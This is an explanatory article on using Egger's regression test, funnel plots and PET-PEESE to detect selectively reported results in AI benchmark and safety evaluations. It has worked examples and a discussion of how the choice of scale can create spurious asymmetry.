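# Egger's regression test on AI benchmark and safety-evaluation results, and where its assumptions fail

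## Missing results and the funnel plot

Medical researchers use Egger's regression test to check a collection of published studies for a pattern that can arise when small studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues proposed it for clinical trials in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997). *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), a study of such methods, lists it among the earliest and most widely used. Readers of artificial intelligence (AI) research have a similar problem. They see only the results that a company, university group or testing firm chose to publish, and would like to know whether those results can reveal the missing ones.

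Missing results can sometimes be counted directly. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of those specific models, nine of which had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis could count these gaps because model releases are public. The companies may also have run tests in private, but no public list of private tests exists, so readers have only the published results to work from.

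### Scores, failure rates and the people who report them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) builds one from about a hundred small tests, such as naming a bird from a picture or counting the clothes in a closet. On most tests, the model's answer must exactly match the stored answer. The model's score is the share of tests it gets right.

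A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful or whether someone can make it do so. The result is often a failure rate, the share of test cases in which the system behaves in the unwanted way. A chatbot that complies with 12 of 200 requests it should refuse has a failure rate of 6%. A high failure rate is an unwelcome result. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations like these, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a missing one can matter a good deal.

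Developers report on their own models, usually in a "model card" published with the release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues object that a company can use the card to show strengths and leave out failures, and that it can pick the benchmarks or even build them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 release reports and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on bias, privacy and similar matters. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the sampling, which included outside papers only if they contained an evaluation on the topic but included release reports either way. Sampling is less likely to explain the trend within single companies. Meta reported bias tests in some detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for the latest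 release in the sample. One interviewee, speaking of environmental figures, said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad".

Academic groups may also never write up a comparison in which the new method makes no difference, or may leave out a dataset on which it did badly. The best evidence for this comes from medicine, where researchers can trace studies from ethics committee files to journals. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, review that work and conclude that studies with statistically significant or "positive" results are, on average, more likely to be published.

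Independent testers have less freedom to leave out a bad score. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs every widely available model through a common set of tests, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). But testers need access to the models, and Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get new models from those two companies. It is also not always clear who produced a score. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) sorts 64 benchmarks by the origin of their scores and lists some as "unattributed", including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which covers 158 models.

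### Effect size, standard error and precision

Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 benchmark questions. A gets 300 right (75%) and B gets 280 (70%). The effect size is the quantity a study estimates. Here it is the difference in score, and the estimate is 5 percentage points.

Another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, caused by the sources of chance that the calculation counts. The calculation below counts just one source, the draw of questions. Say that A alone is right on 60 questions and B alone on 40, so that exactly one model is right on a quarter of them. Writing *q* for that share, *d* for the difference in score and *n* for the number of questions:

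SE = √((*q* − *d*²) / *n*) = √((0.25 − 0.0025) / 400) ≈ 0.025

The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so precision, which is one divided by the standard error, is 0.4. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions because *n* is under a square root. With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points and precision rises to 0.8. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, as large as the difference itself.

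A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies that the analyst considers similar enough. More precise results get more weight, as the Cochrane handbook for medical reviewers describes. The usual weight is one divided by the squared standard error, so a comparison on 1,600 questions gets sixteen times the weight of one on 100. The analyst therefore needs an effect size and a standard error from every study, which reviews of AI research do not always have. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a large review of methods that use only part of an AI system for each input, recorded whether reports found an improvement but not how large it was. Without effect sizes, the reviewers could not draw funnel plots, so they compared how often preprints and papers with a named journal or conference reported improvements.

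Selective reporting means deciding whether or how to publish a result after seeing it. For example, a company reports selectively if it tests A against B and publishes only if A wins. If it publishes nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it withheld a result or never ran the test, which would not be selective reporting.

### How the funnel gets its shape

Suppose many groups compare A and B, each on its own fresh draw of questions, and the true difference is 5 points. A funnel plot is a scatter plot with one dot for each result, showing effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis. Zero standard error is at the top, so the biggest studies are highest.

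Nearly all groups with 1,600 questions will get results close to 5, while results from groups with 100 questions will vary widely, and some will show B ahead. If results differ only by chance, about 95% of them will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. That distance is proportional to the standard error, so the boundaries on the plot are two straight lines that meet at the top. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, a 2011 guide for medical reviewers by Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, describes this triangle. In practice it is centred on the combined estimate, because nobody knows the true value.

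Now suppose each group publishes only if A leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If the errors are normally distributed, this rule gives the following numbers.

| Questions per comparison | Standard error (points) | Middle 95% of all results | Share published | Average published difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | −4.8 to 14.8 | 17% | 12.4 |
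| 400 | 2.5 | 0.1 to 9.9 | 52% | 6.9 |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 2.6 to 7.4 | 98% | 5.1 |

Almost all of the large comparisons remain, but only about one in six of the smallest does. Those few met the threshold because chance inflated their results, so on average they report more than twice the true difference. On the plot, the lower left empties while the lower right stays filled. (For failure rates, where high numbers are the unwelcome ones, the lower right would empty instead.) This is a small-study effect, a tendency for less precise studies to report systematically different effects, whatever the cause.

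How much this biases a meta-analysis depends on the mix of studies. With equal numbers of groups at each size, the weighted average of the published results would be 5.3 points, close to the true value, because the large comparisons get most of the weight. If every group had used 100 questions, the average would be 12.4 points, and the plot would not reveal the problem because the points would form a horizontal row instead of a funnel.

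Richard Light and David Pillemer introduced the funnel plot in *Summing Up*, their 1984 book on reviewing research, and it was first used in education and psychology. Lau, Ioannidis and colleagues (2006), in *The case of the misleading funnel plot*, quote Light and Pillemer's original description, in which publication bias should leave "a bite out of the funnel". When Lau and colleagues showed researchers simulated plots, some with publication bias and some without, the researchers told them apart with 53% accuracy, close to chance. Egger's test uses a regression instead of visual judgment.

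### Three kinds of missing result

Sterne and colleagues distinguish three things that selective reporting can do to a meta-analysis, and each has a counterpart in AI.

Publication bias in the narrow sense occurs when a whole study goes unpublished because of its results. For example, a company might run a safety evaluation, dislike the failure rate and publish nothing. The table above shows a simulation of this bias.

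A study can also be published with one of its outcomes left out. Page and colleagues cite a comparison of 227 medical trial protocols with the 333 articles that came out of them, in which 7% of the planned primary outcomes and 19% of the secondary ones went unreported. A later check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals found that results were missing for 42% of the outcomes specified in advance. Researchers can count these omissions because a protocol names the outcomes before anyone has seen the data. A reader of a model card with nine benchmark scores can't tell whether the company ran nine benchmarks or fifteen. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were still only beginning to emerge in 2026. On a funnel plot for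 the omitted benchmark, the result is missing just as it would be if the study had never been published.

When researchers try several analyses and report the best, their result appears on the funnel plot, but in the wrong place. An AI developer can try many variations, such as different prompts, scoring rules or versions of the model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) analyses another form of this selection, in which developers submit the best of many private variants to a public leaderboard. Selection inflates results more when samples are small, because the attempts scatter more widely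 and the luckiest one lies further from the truth.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer picked the most flattering set-up or two groups honestly got different results. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point to Google's Gemini report, which gave a score of 71.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt. Outside researchers, also using five examples, got 65.22%. Picking the most flattering set-up could produce a gap of that size, but so could ordinary differences in prompt wording or model version.

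### What the inference needs

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* stresses that an asymmetrical funnel plot is consistent with missing results but does not prove that any are missing. A symmetrical plot does not rule them out either. Sterne and colleagues describe a case in which the published findings point in both directions and the unreported ones point in neither. Two rival companies would produce such a symmetrical plot if each published its wins and withheld the ties.

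Inferring withheld results from the shape of the plot requires several assumptions. The standard errors have to vary, or there is no funnel. They also have to be correct, since an underestimated error makes an imprecise result look precise, and they must not depend mathematically on the effect size, as they do for some measures such as the logarithm of an odds ratio. The results have to be independent. If twenty papers score their models on the same 200 questions, an unusual set of questions can shift all twenty points in the same direction. The true effects have to be comparable, or at least must not change with precision. Differences between studies' true effects, called heterogeneity, can look much like suppression. Lau and colleagues show a funnel plot of trials of an asthma drug in children that was originally interpreted as a sign of publication bias, but it gives a different impression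 when the trials are grouped by the children's age or by study design. Finally, imprecise results have to be withheld more often than precise ones. That is a fair guess in medicine, because large trials are harder to hide than small ones. It is a weaker guess for model cards, because a company can omit a score on 10,000 questions as easily as a score on 100.

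## Running Egger's test and reading the result

Egger's test is a regression, a method of fitting a line to a scatter of points. The analyst divides each published effect size *y* by its standard error SE and regresses that ratio on precision:

*y*/SE = *a* + *b* × (1/SE)

The Egger intercept *a* is the height of the line at zero precision, and *b* is its slope. If every study estimates the same true effect and nobody withholds a result, the ratio rises in proportion to precision, so the points scatter around a line through the origin and *a* differs from zero only by chance. If the less precise studies report larger effects than the others, their ratios are too high for their precision. Their points are at the left of the graph, so they raise that end of the line and make *a* positive.

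Multiplying both sides by SE gives the same line as it would appear on a funnel plot:

*y* = *b* + *a* × SE

Here *a* is the slope and *b* is the intercept. The first regression minimises the sum of (*y*/SE − *a* − *b*/SE)² over all results. Each term equals (1/SE²) × (*y* − *b* − *a* × SE)², and the second regression minimises the sum of these same terms if the analyst weights each result by 1/SE². Both regressions therefore give the same *a* and *b*. *meta bias*, the manual page for the test in the commercial statistics program Stata, uses the weighted form, so its output lists *a* as the coefficient on the standard error. A reader who takes the intercept from that output will get *b* instead of *a*.

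Since *y* and SE are in the same units, the intercept *a* has no units. Its sign depends on which results people would want to withhold. Withholding disappointing results from small evaluations makes *a* positive for benchmark gains and negative for failure rates. Egger and colleagues mostly found negative intercepts because they used the logarithm of the odds ratio for bad outcomes such as death, which is below zero when a treatment helps.

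The other coefficient, *b*, is the effect that the line predicts at a standard error of zero, which would require a study with unlimited questions. It is therefore an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on how close the relation is to a straight line.

### A worked example

In an invented example, ten groups compare a new training method with an old one, each on its own fresh questions. By the formula for models A and B above, a group needs about 2,500 questions to get a standard error of 1 point, and about 100 to get a standard error of 5 points.

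| Standard error | Precision | Two reported gains (points) | Gain ÷ standard error | Gain on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4, 3 | 4.0, 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6, 4 | 3.0, 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 7, 4.5 | 2.8, 1.8 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10, 6 | 2.5, 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 12, 7 | 2.4, 1.4 | 9.5 |

The ten precisions average 0.47 and the ten ratios average 2.44. The squared deviations of precision from its mean add up to 0.816, and the products of the two sets of deviations add up to 1.632. So:

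*b* = 1.632 / 0.816 = 2.0

*a* = 2.44 − 2.0 × 0.47 = 1.5

Each ratio lies exactly 0.5 above or below the line. The residual variance is 10 × 0.5² / 8 = 0.3125, where 8 is the number of results minus the two fitted coefficients (the "degrees of freedom"). Its square root is 0.56, which gives the standard error of *a*:

SE(*a*) = 0.56 × √(1/10 + 0.47²/0.816) ≈ 0.34

Dividing 1.5 by 0.34 gives *t* = 4.41. With 8 degrees of freedom, *p* is about 0.002, so an intercept this far from zero would be very unusual if there were no small-study effect.

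Reported gains rise by 1.5 points for every extra point of standard error. The fixed-effect average, which weights each result by 1/SE², is 4.3 points, while the regression line predicts a gain of only 2.0 points at a standard error of zero.

The *p*-value depends on how much scatter the analyst allows. Each gain has been divided by its own standard error, so if the standard errors are right, the ratios should vary around the line with a standard deviation of about 1. Here the figure is 0.56. If the analyst doesn't let the scatter fall below sampling error, the standard error of *a* rises to 0.61, the test statistic falls to 2.46, and *p* is about 0.014 under the normal distribution, or 0.039 under the *t* distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. *Regression Test for Funnel Plot Asymmetry*, the help page for metafor, a package in the statistics language R, describes versions with and without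 this limit. The classical setting would give 0.002 for these data and the default 0.014, so anyone reporting "Egger's test, *p* = 0.002" should say which setting they used.

Scatter this small would occur only about 4% of the time if the ten results were independent and their standard errors correct. In real data, it would be a reason to check whether the groups overstated their standard errors or used some of the same questions.

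The result also depends heavily on the two most precise studies. Removing them raises the *p*-value from 0.014 to 0.16, although the line doesn't move, because the two studies in each pair lie equally far above and below it.

### How large is an intercept of 1.5?

A *p*-value is a poor measure of how much selection there was. Economists often use a rule of thumb from Doucouliagos and Stanley instead. The rule classes selection as "little to modest" if the coefficient is below 1 in absolute value or not statistically significant. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis of company ratings, applies it. The coefficient in the example is above that threshold.

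Suppose the true difference is zero and groups publish only gains of more than 1.96 standard errors. The average published gain is then 2.34 standard errors at every level of precision, so the intercept *a* is 2.34, and 97.5% of the results are missing. In the earlier simulation of models A and B, where the true difference was 5 points, the same publication rule would give an intercept of about 1.7 in a large collection, with 44% of the results missing. The intercept therefore can't be converted into a number of withheld results without knowing the true effect, which the meta-analysis was meant to estimate. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* makes the same criticism of regression tests in general.

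### The evidence from 1997 and the replies to it

Egger and colleagues checked their test on meta-analyses of medical trials for which a single large trial of the same treatment later provided better evidence. They found eight usable pairs, and counted a pair as concordant if both effects pointed the same way and the meta-analysis's estimate was within 30% of the large trial's. Four pairs were concordant, and in the four discordant pairs the meta-analysis always showed the larger benefit.

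The test found asymmetry in three of the four discordant pairs and in none of the concordant ones. The remaining discordant meta-analysis, on aspirin for preventing pre-eclampsia, had only six trials. When the researchers added nine later trials, its intercept became −1.49, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.20 to −0.79. These results are encouraging, but eight pairs is a very small sample.

They then ran the test on 37 meta-analyses from four leading medical journals and 38 Cochrane reviews, and found asymmetry in 14 of the journal meta-analyses (38%) and five of the Cochrane reviews (13%). They counted *p* below 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05, as evidence of asymmetry because most meta-analyses contain few trials and the test would otherwise miss asymmetry too often.

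Several researchers objected in letters to the journal. In *Asymmetry detected in funnel plot was probably due to true heterogeneity*, Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) defended their own meta-analysis, one of the three asymmetrical cases, which covered hospital consultations by specialists in the care of old people. They had already reported that effects differed between programmes, and that results were better in programmes where the consultant controlled whether staff carried out the recommendations and in those with long-term patient follow-up. The large trial used for comparison also took place in a health system where ordinary care included a good deal of geriatric expertise, so the programme had less to add.

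In their reply, Egger, Davey Smith and Minder accepted that larger studies may implement a complex treatment less thoroughly, and they praised the analysis by Stuck and colleagues as a good example of looking for heterogeneity. They still maintained that the combined estimate was likely to mislead. Both points can be true, but the concession matters more to anyone looking for withheld results, because one of the test's three successes may have had nothing to do with missing trials.

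Seagroatt and Stratton pointed out that a threshold of 0.1 produces false alarms in 10% of unbiased meta-analyses. The test would therefore flag about four of the 38 Cochrane reviews by chance alone, and it flagged five. The 14 journal meta-analyses it flagged are much harder to attribute to chance. However, at the 0.05 threshold the test would have caught only one of the four discordant pairs. Egger and colleagues also ran the first regression both with and without extra weights and kept whichever intercept was further from zero, which must push the false-alarm rate above 10%. According to Stata, Sterne and Egger later advised strongly against the extra weights because they have no theoretical justification.

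Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment that cut the rate of a bad outcome from 40% to 10%, with no results withheld, and got an intercept of −0.45 instead of zero. Egger, Davey Smith and Minder repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found false alarms in 9.63% of runs at the 10% significance level, close to the expected rate. Both findings can be right if the shift in the intercept is real but too small to detect in a single meta-analysis of ten trials. Later work has supported the broader criticism that the test can give too many false alarms even when nothing is withheld. According to Stata's documentation, this happens when the true effect is large or when the data compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. Statisticians have since designed separate tests for proportions and odds ratios.

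Vandenbroucke asked what readers should do with a positive result. The test assumes that any bias is in the small trials, but someone might also have stopped a large trial at a convenient moment or "massaged" its data, so a significant intercept doesn't show which studies to distrust.

### Asymmetry without suppression

Sterne and colleagues group the possible causes of asymmetry into five categories: reporting biases, poor methods in small studies, true heterogeneity, statistical artefacts and chance. Reporting biases include withholding results, but researchers may also publish disappointing trials later, or in a language the reviewer didn't search. They cite favourable studies more often, so a reviewer who follows citations finds more of them, and they publish some favourable studies more than once. Except for withheld results, the missing results are public, and a better search could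 find them.

Small studies also tend to have weaker methods. If a small AI group tunes its own method carefully and runs the rival with default settings, it will report an inflated gain even if it publishes every comparison.

True heterogeneity causes asymmetry when effect size is correlated with study size. In medicine, early trials are often small and enrol high-risk patients, who have the most to gain. Sterne and colleagues show a simulated example with three groups of studies, each with a different true effect. Egger's test gives *p* below 0.001 for all the studies combined, but *p* above 0.49 within each group.

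Stata has a real example, with 19 studies of whether teachers' expectations affect their pupils' IQ scores. The default version of Egger's test gives a coefficient of 1.83 and *p* = 0.01, which looks like evidence of missing studies. But the studies differ in how long the teachers had known the pupils before researchers gave them the false expectations. Effects were generally larger where they had known them for a week or less. When the analyst adds this difference to the regression, the coefficient falls to 0.30 and *p* rises to 0.68. That is good evidence that the original asymmetry came largely from prior contact, although with 19 studies it can't exclude some suppression as well. (The classical version of the test gives *p* = 0.057 before the adjustment, so in this case the choice of version decides whether the result passes the 0.05 threshold.)

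The artefacts include the built-in link between odds ratios and their standard errors. Some funnel plots will also be asymmetric by chance, even with perfect data and full publication.

The location of the gap on the funnel plot helps distinguish these causes. Sterne and colleagues recommend marking the usual thresholds of statistical significance on the plot. Suppression is a plausible explanation if the gap lies where results would be non-significant, but something else is probably responsible if it lies where they would be significant and welcome.

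A meta-analysis of small trials found that intravenous magnesium saved lives after a heart attack, but ISIS-4, a later trial of 58,050 patients, found no benefit. The funnel plot of the magnesium trials is strikingly asymmetrical. However, many of the small trials that favoured magnesium were not statistically significant, so a rule of publishing only significant results would have excluded them. Flaws in the small trials, or improvements in the other treatments patients received, could explain some of the difference between the small trials and ISIS-4.

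The same case shows how asymmetry can affect the choice of average. A fixed-effect analysis gives ISIS-4 90% of the weight and finds no benefit. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, gives them more equal weight, so the small trials dominate and magnesium appears to work. When the two averages differ, Sterne and colleagues advise asking whether the treatment could plausibly be more effective in small studies.

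### When the test is worth running

Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because the test then has too little power (the probability of detecting a real effect) to tell a real pattern from chance. With substantial heterogeneity, the minimum may be well above ten. They also advise against the test when all the standard errors are similar, as they will be if every paper uses the same 500-question benchmark.

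Ten studies is a lenient minimum. Lau and colleagues put the number needed for adequate power at about 30 in general, and say that even 60 is not enough for an odds ratio of 0.67. If the true intercept in the worked example were 0.75, half the value found above, with the same ten standard errors and scatter due only to sampling error, the test would give *p* below 0.1 only about a third of the time. A company or research field that passes Egger's test may therefore still have withheld results.

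In 2007, Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed four conditions for using these tests, and Stata's documentation repeats them. Here they serve as a checklist for the worked example.

| Check | Why it matters | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten studies, by the usual reading | With fewer, the test misses most asymmetry | 10 |
| At least one statistically significant result | If there are none, nobody can have favoured significant results for publication | 7 of 10 |
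| No significant heterogeneity, and *I*² below 50% | Differences in true effects can tilt the funnel | *Q* = 8.6, *p* ≈ 0.48; *I*² = 0% |
| Largest variance more than 4 times the smallest | Otherwise the plot is closer to a flat row than a funnel | 25 |

The variance is the squared standard error, so the last condition requires the largest standard error to be more than twice the smallest. For benchmark comparisons like the one in the example, the largest question set must therefore be more than four times the size of the smallest.

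*Q* measures heterogeneity. To calculate it, the analyst takes each result's distance from the fixed-effect average, divides it by that result's standard error, squares the answer and adds up the squares across all results. If results differ only by chance, *Q* should be close to the number of studies minus one, here 9. *I*² is the share of *Q* above that number, or zero if *Q* is smaller. Ioannidis and Trikalinos counted heterogeneity as significant at *p* below 0.10.

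The example shows no significant heterogeneity, even though its effects clearly rise with the standard error. *Q* reflects differences of any kind, and the small studies are so imprecise that their high results add little to it. Egger's test has more power to detect this trend because it tests for it specifically. A nonsignificant *Q* is therefore weak evidence that the studies measured the same thing.

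Few meta-analyses meet all four conditions. Ioannidis and Trikalinos checked 6,873 from the Cochrane database, and 366 (5%) did. When they counted only the largest meta-analysis from each review, the share was 12%. The most common problem was having fewer than ten studies, and about half of the 6,873 had no significant result.

They also looked at 60 journal meta-analyses that used Egger's test, and found that seven met the conditions. Eleven of the 60 reported publication bias, and all 11 had large and significant heterogeneity. The other 49 reported no evidence of publication bias, which readers could easily find reassuring even though the test had little chance of detecting any.

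A collection can meet all four technical conditions and still be unsuitable. If the results are not independent, for example, the analyst needs a version of the test built for dependent results. Sterne and colleagues also recommend choosing the test in advance and reporting every test used, since different tests often disagree. Lau and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of breastfeeding and blood pressure in which Egger's test gave *p* = 0.033 and a rank-based test gave 0.186, so an analyst who ran both could report only the result they preferred.

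The direction of the asymmetry also matters. If the small studies show less benefit than the large ones, Sterne and colleagues think publication bias can probably be ruled out, even if the test is significant. Their advice is for randomised medical trials, and they say it is unclear whether it applies to other kinds of study, which include AI benchmark results.

### PET-PEESE

If the funnel is asymmetrical because of selective reporting, the ordinary average is too high. An analyst can use PET-PEESE, a pair of regressions, to estimate what the average would have been with no results missing. *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, by the economists Stanley and Doucouliagos, introduced the combined procedure.

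PET, the precision-effect test, is Egger's regression with attention moved from *a* to *b*. It tests whether *b*, the predicted effect at a standard error of zero, differs from zero. As an estimate of the true effect, though, *b* tends to be too low when there is a real effect. The reason lies in how selection works. Suppose the true effect is μ and groups publish only results above 1.96 standard errors. The average published result is then:

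μ + SE × λ(*c*), where *c* = 1.96 − μ/SE

λ(*c*) is the average of a standard normal variable, given that it exceeds *c*. If μ is zero, *c* is always 1.96 and λ is always 2.34, so published effects rise with the standard error in a straight line, as PET assumes. If μ is above zero, very precise studies almost always pass the threshold, and λ is close to zero for them. The relation is then nearly flat at first and bends upwards as studies get less precise. A straight line through that curve meets the axis too low.

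PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error, replaces the line with a curve that is flat at zero:

*y* = *B* + *C* × SE²

The analyst again weights results by 1/SE² and takes *B* as the corrected effect. The usual rule for choosing between the two regressions is to report *B* if PET rejects a true effect of zero, and *b* if it doesn't. Stanley and Doucouliagos recommend reporting one of these estimates even when the Egger intercept is not significant, because the test of *a* has low power.

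They tried the procedure on simulated collections of 80 estimates, running each condition 10,000 times. In some collections, every reported estimate was selected by drawing new data until the result was significant and positive. In others, only some of the estimates were selected this way. These are the average estimates when true effects varied modestly between studies (*I*² of 25%).

| True effect | Share selected | Fixed-effect average | PET | PEESE | PET-PEESE |
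|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The combined rule, PET-PEESE, does well here, and it improves most on the ordinary average when there is no true effect. It does much worse when the true effects vary widely. With an *I*² of 85%, an average true effect of zero and full selection, it gives 0.72, while the ordinary average gives 1.20.

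The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. In the simulation of models A and B, the weighted average was 5.3 points, close to the true difference of 5. A large published collection would give a PEESE estimate of 4.6 and a PET estimate of 2.9, both further from the true value.

On real data the corrections can be drastic. Stanley and Doucouliagos applied PEESE to 39 estimates of the "value of a statistical life", a figure that governments use to decide how much to spend on safety, and the average fell from $9.5 million to $1.67 million. Nobody knows the true value, so this example doesn't show that the lower figure is correct.

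Researchers disagree about how far to trust the method. Stanley, Doucouliagos and Havranek (2023) report that PET-PEESE removes nearly all of the selection bias from meta-analyses of correlations under conditions typical of psychology, even though a correlation and its standard error are mathematically linked. Sterne and colleagues are more doubtful about extrapolating the regression line in general, because it is hard to tell bias from heterogeneity or chance. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* notes that even proponents of regression methods have raised concerns about how well these methods perform when heterogeneity is high.

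In the worked example, the decision rule gives a different "corrected" gain for the same ten results depending on a software setting. PET gives 2.0 points and PEESE gives 3.4. With the observed scatter, PET has *p* = 0.012, so at the 5% level the rule selects the PEESE estimate. If the scatter is not allowed to fall below sampling error, PET has *p* = 0.07 and the rule selects the PET estimate. A careful analyst would report both.

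## Choosing a scale for benchmark scores

In the worked example, standard errors differed because the groups used question sets of different sizes. On a public benchmark, every model usually answers the same questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Like the earlier formula, this one accounts only for variation from the draw of questions. When *n* is the same for every result, the standard error depends only on the score. Egger's test then compares each score with a number calculated from that score, so it can find a strong relation even if every result is public.

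### One test on three scales

The coding benchmark HumanEval has 164 questions. If a model answers a fraction *p* of them correctly, an analyst can leave the score as a percentage or convert it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. Log odds have no upper limit, so high scores don't bunch up as percentages do near 100%. A less familiar option is the arcsine scale, which converts the score to arcsin(√*p*), an angle in radians.

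Converting a score also converts its standard error. To a good approximation, the new standard error is the old one multiplied by the steepness of the conversion curve at that score. The steepness is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for log odds and 1/(2√(*p*(1 − *p*))) for the arcsine, which gives:

SE of log odds = 1/√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*))

SE on the arcsine scale = 1/(2√*n*)

| Score | Raw standard error (points) | Log odds | Standard error of log odds | Arcsine value | Standard error of arcsine value |
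|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.785 | 0.039 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.20 | 0.26 | 1.249 | 0.039 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 2.94 | 0.36 | 1.345 | 0.039 |

Better scores look more precise as percentages and less precise as log odds.

Suppose ten models score 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%, and all ten results are public. If we ignore rounding to whole questions, the classical version of Egger's test gives an intercept of −16.5 on the raw scores (*p* = 0.00003) and +16.2 on the log odds (*p* = 0.0002). Both are very large by the economists' rule of thumb, under which, as *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* explains, a significant coefficient between 1 and 2 already counts as substantial selection. Withholding poor scores from small tests makes the intercept positive, so an analyst working in log odds would report overwhelming evidence of suppression. A colleague using the raw scores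 would see asymmetry in the wrong direction and might rule suppression out.

The change of sign should make a reader suspicious of both. Converting the scores keeps the same ten results in the same order, so it can't create or fill a gap left by a withheld result. On the arcsine scale, all ten results have a precision of 25.6, so they form a single vertical column on Egger's graph. Any line through the middle of the column fits equally well, so the intercept has no definite value. The slopes on the other two scales therefore came entirely from the formulas for the standard error.

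Below 50%, both artefacts reverse. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so for ten models scoring from 5% to 50% the intercept is +16.5 on raw scores and −16.2 on log odds. Most models might score below 50% on a hard new benchmark at first and above it later. An analyst who tested the raw scores at both times could find "suppression" first and its opposite later, although nobody had changed what they published. If scores were spread evenly from 5% to 95%, the effects below and above 50% would cancel and the intercept would be zero, which would be just as uninformative.

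Using question sets of different sizes weakens the link between a score and its standard error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% and two groups each test it on 100 fresh questions. By chance, one gets 94% and the other 86%. Their raw standard errors are 2.4 and 3.5 points, so the lucky group appears more precise and gets about twice the weight in a fixed-effect average. On the log-odds scale the standard errors are 0.42 and 0.29, so the lucky group appears less precise. The arcsine scale gives both groups the same standard error. When question sets differ in size, standard errors on this scale vary only with *n*, which is variation Egger's test can legitimately use.

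The choice of scale can change whether Egger's test is significant. In *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention*, a review of AI systems that recognise risky working postures, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026) ran the test on five performance measures, each on the raw, log-odds and arcsine scales. Twelve of the 15 tests were significant. For accuracy, with 241 estimates from 21 studies, the test was significant on the raw and log-odds scales but not on the arcsine scale. For specificity, the share of safe postures that the system correctly classed as safe, it was significant on the raw and arcsine scales but not on the log-odds scale (*p* = 0.82).

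The built-in link could explain the accuracy result. But the arcsine version was still significant for three of the five measures, so the link can't explain everything. Many of the estimates came from different algorithms tested on the same data, and *I*² was close to 100% throughout, which would make any version of the test hard to trust.

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret recommend log odds as the main scale because it brought the scores closest to a normal distribution. That is a reasonable argument for averaging scores in log odds, but it has no bearing on whether a score and its standard error are independent, which Egger's test requires. The choice of scale also affects the average. Pooled accuracy was 84.5% on the raw scale, 86.9% on the arcsine scale and 89.5% in log odds.

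### The same problem in medicine

Medical reviewers have met this problem with death rates. Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues (2014), in *In meta-analyses of proportion studies*, simulated collections of studies that each reported a single proportion, with no results withheld. When the proportions were extreme, plots of log odds against precision were asymmetrical, but plots of log odds against the number of patients were not. They found the same in published death rates around surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery, where the precision plot could look asymmetrical even when the plot against patient numbers showed no sign of publication bias.

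If one hospital has two deaths among 200 patients and another has ten among 200, their standard errors on the log-odds scale are 0.71 and 0.32. The hospitals with the fewest deaths therefore appear at the bottom of the funnel plot, where small studies normally appear, even if all the hospitals are the same size. Similarly, on a benchmark where models make few mistakes, the results with the fewest wrong answers have the largest standard errors, even if every model answers the same number of questions.

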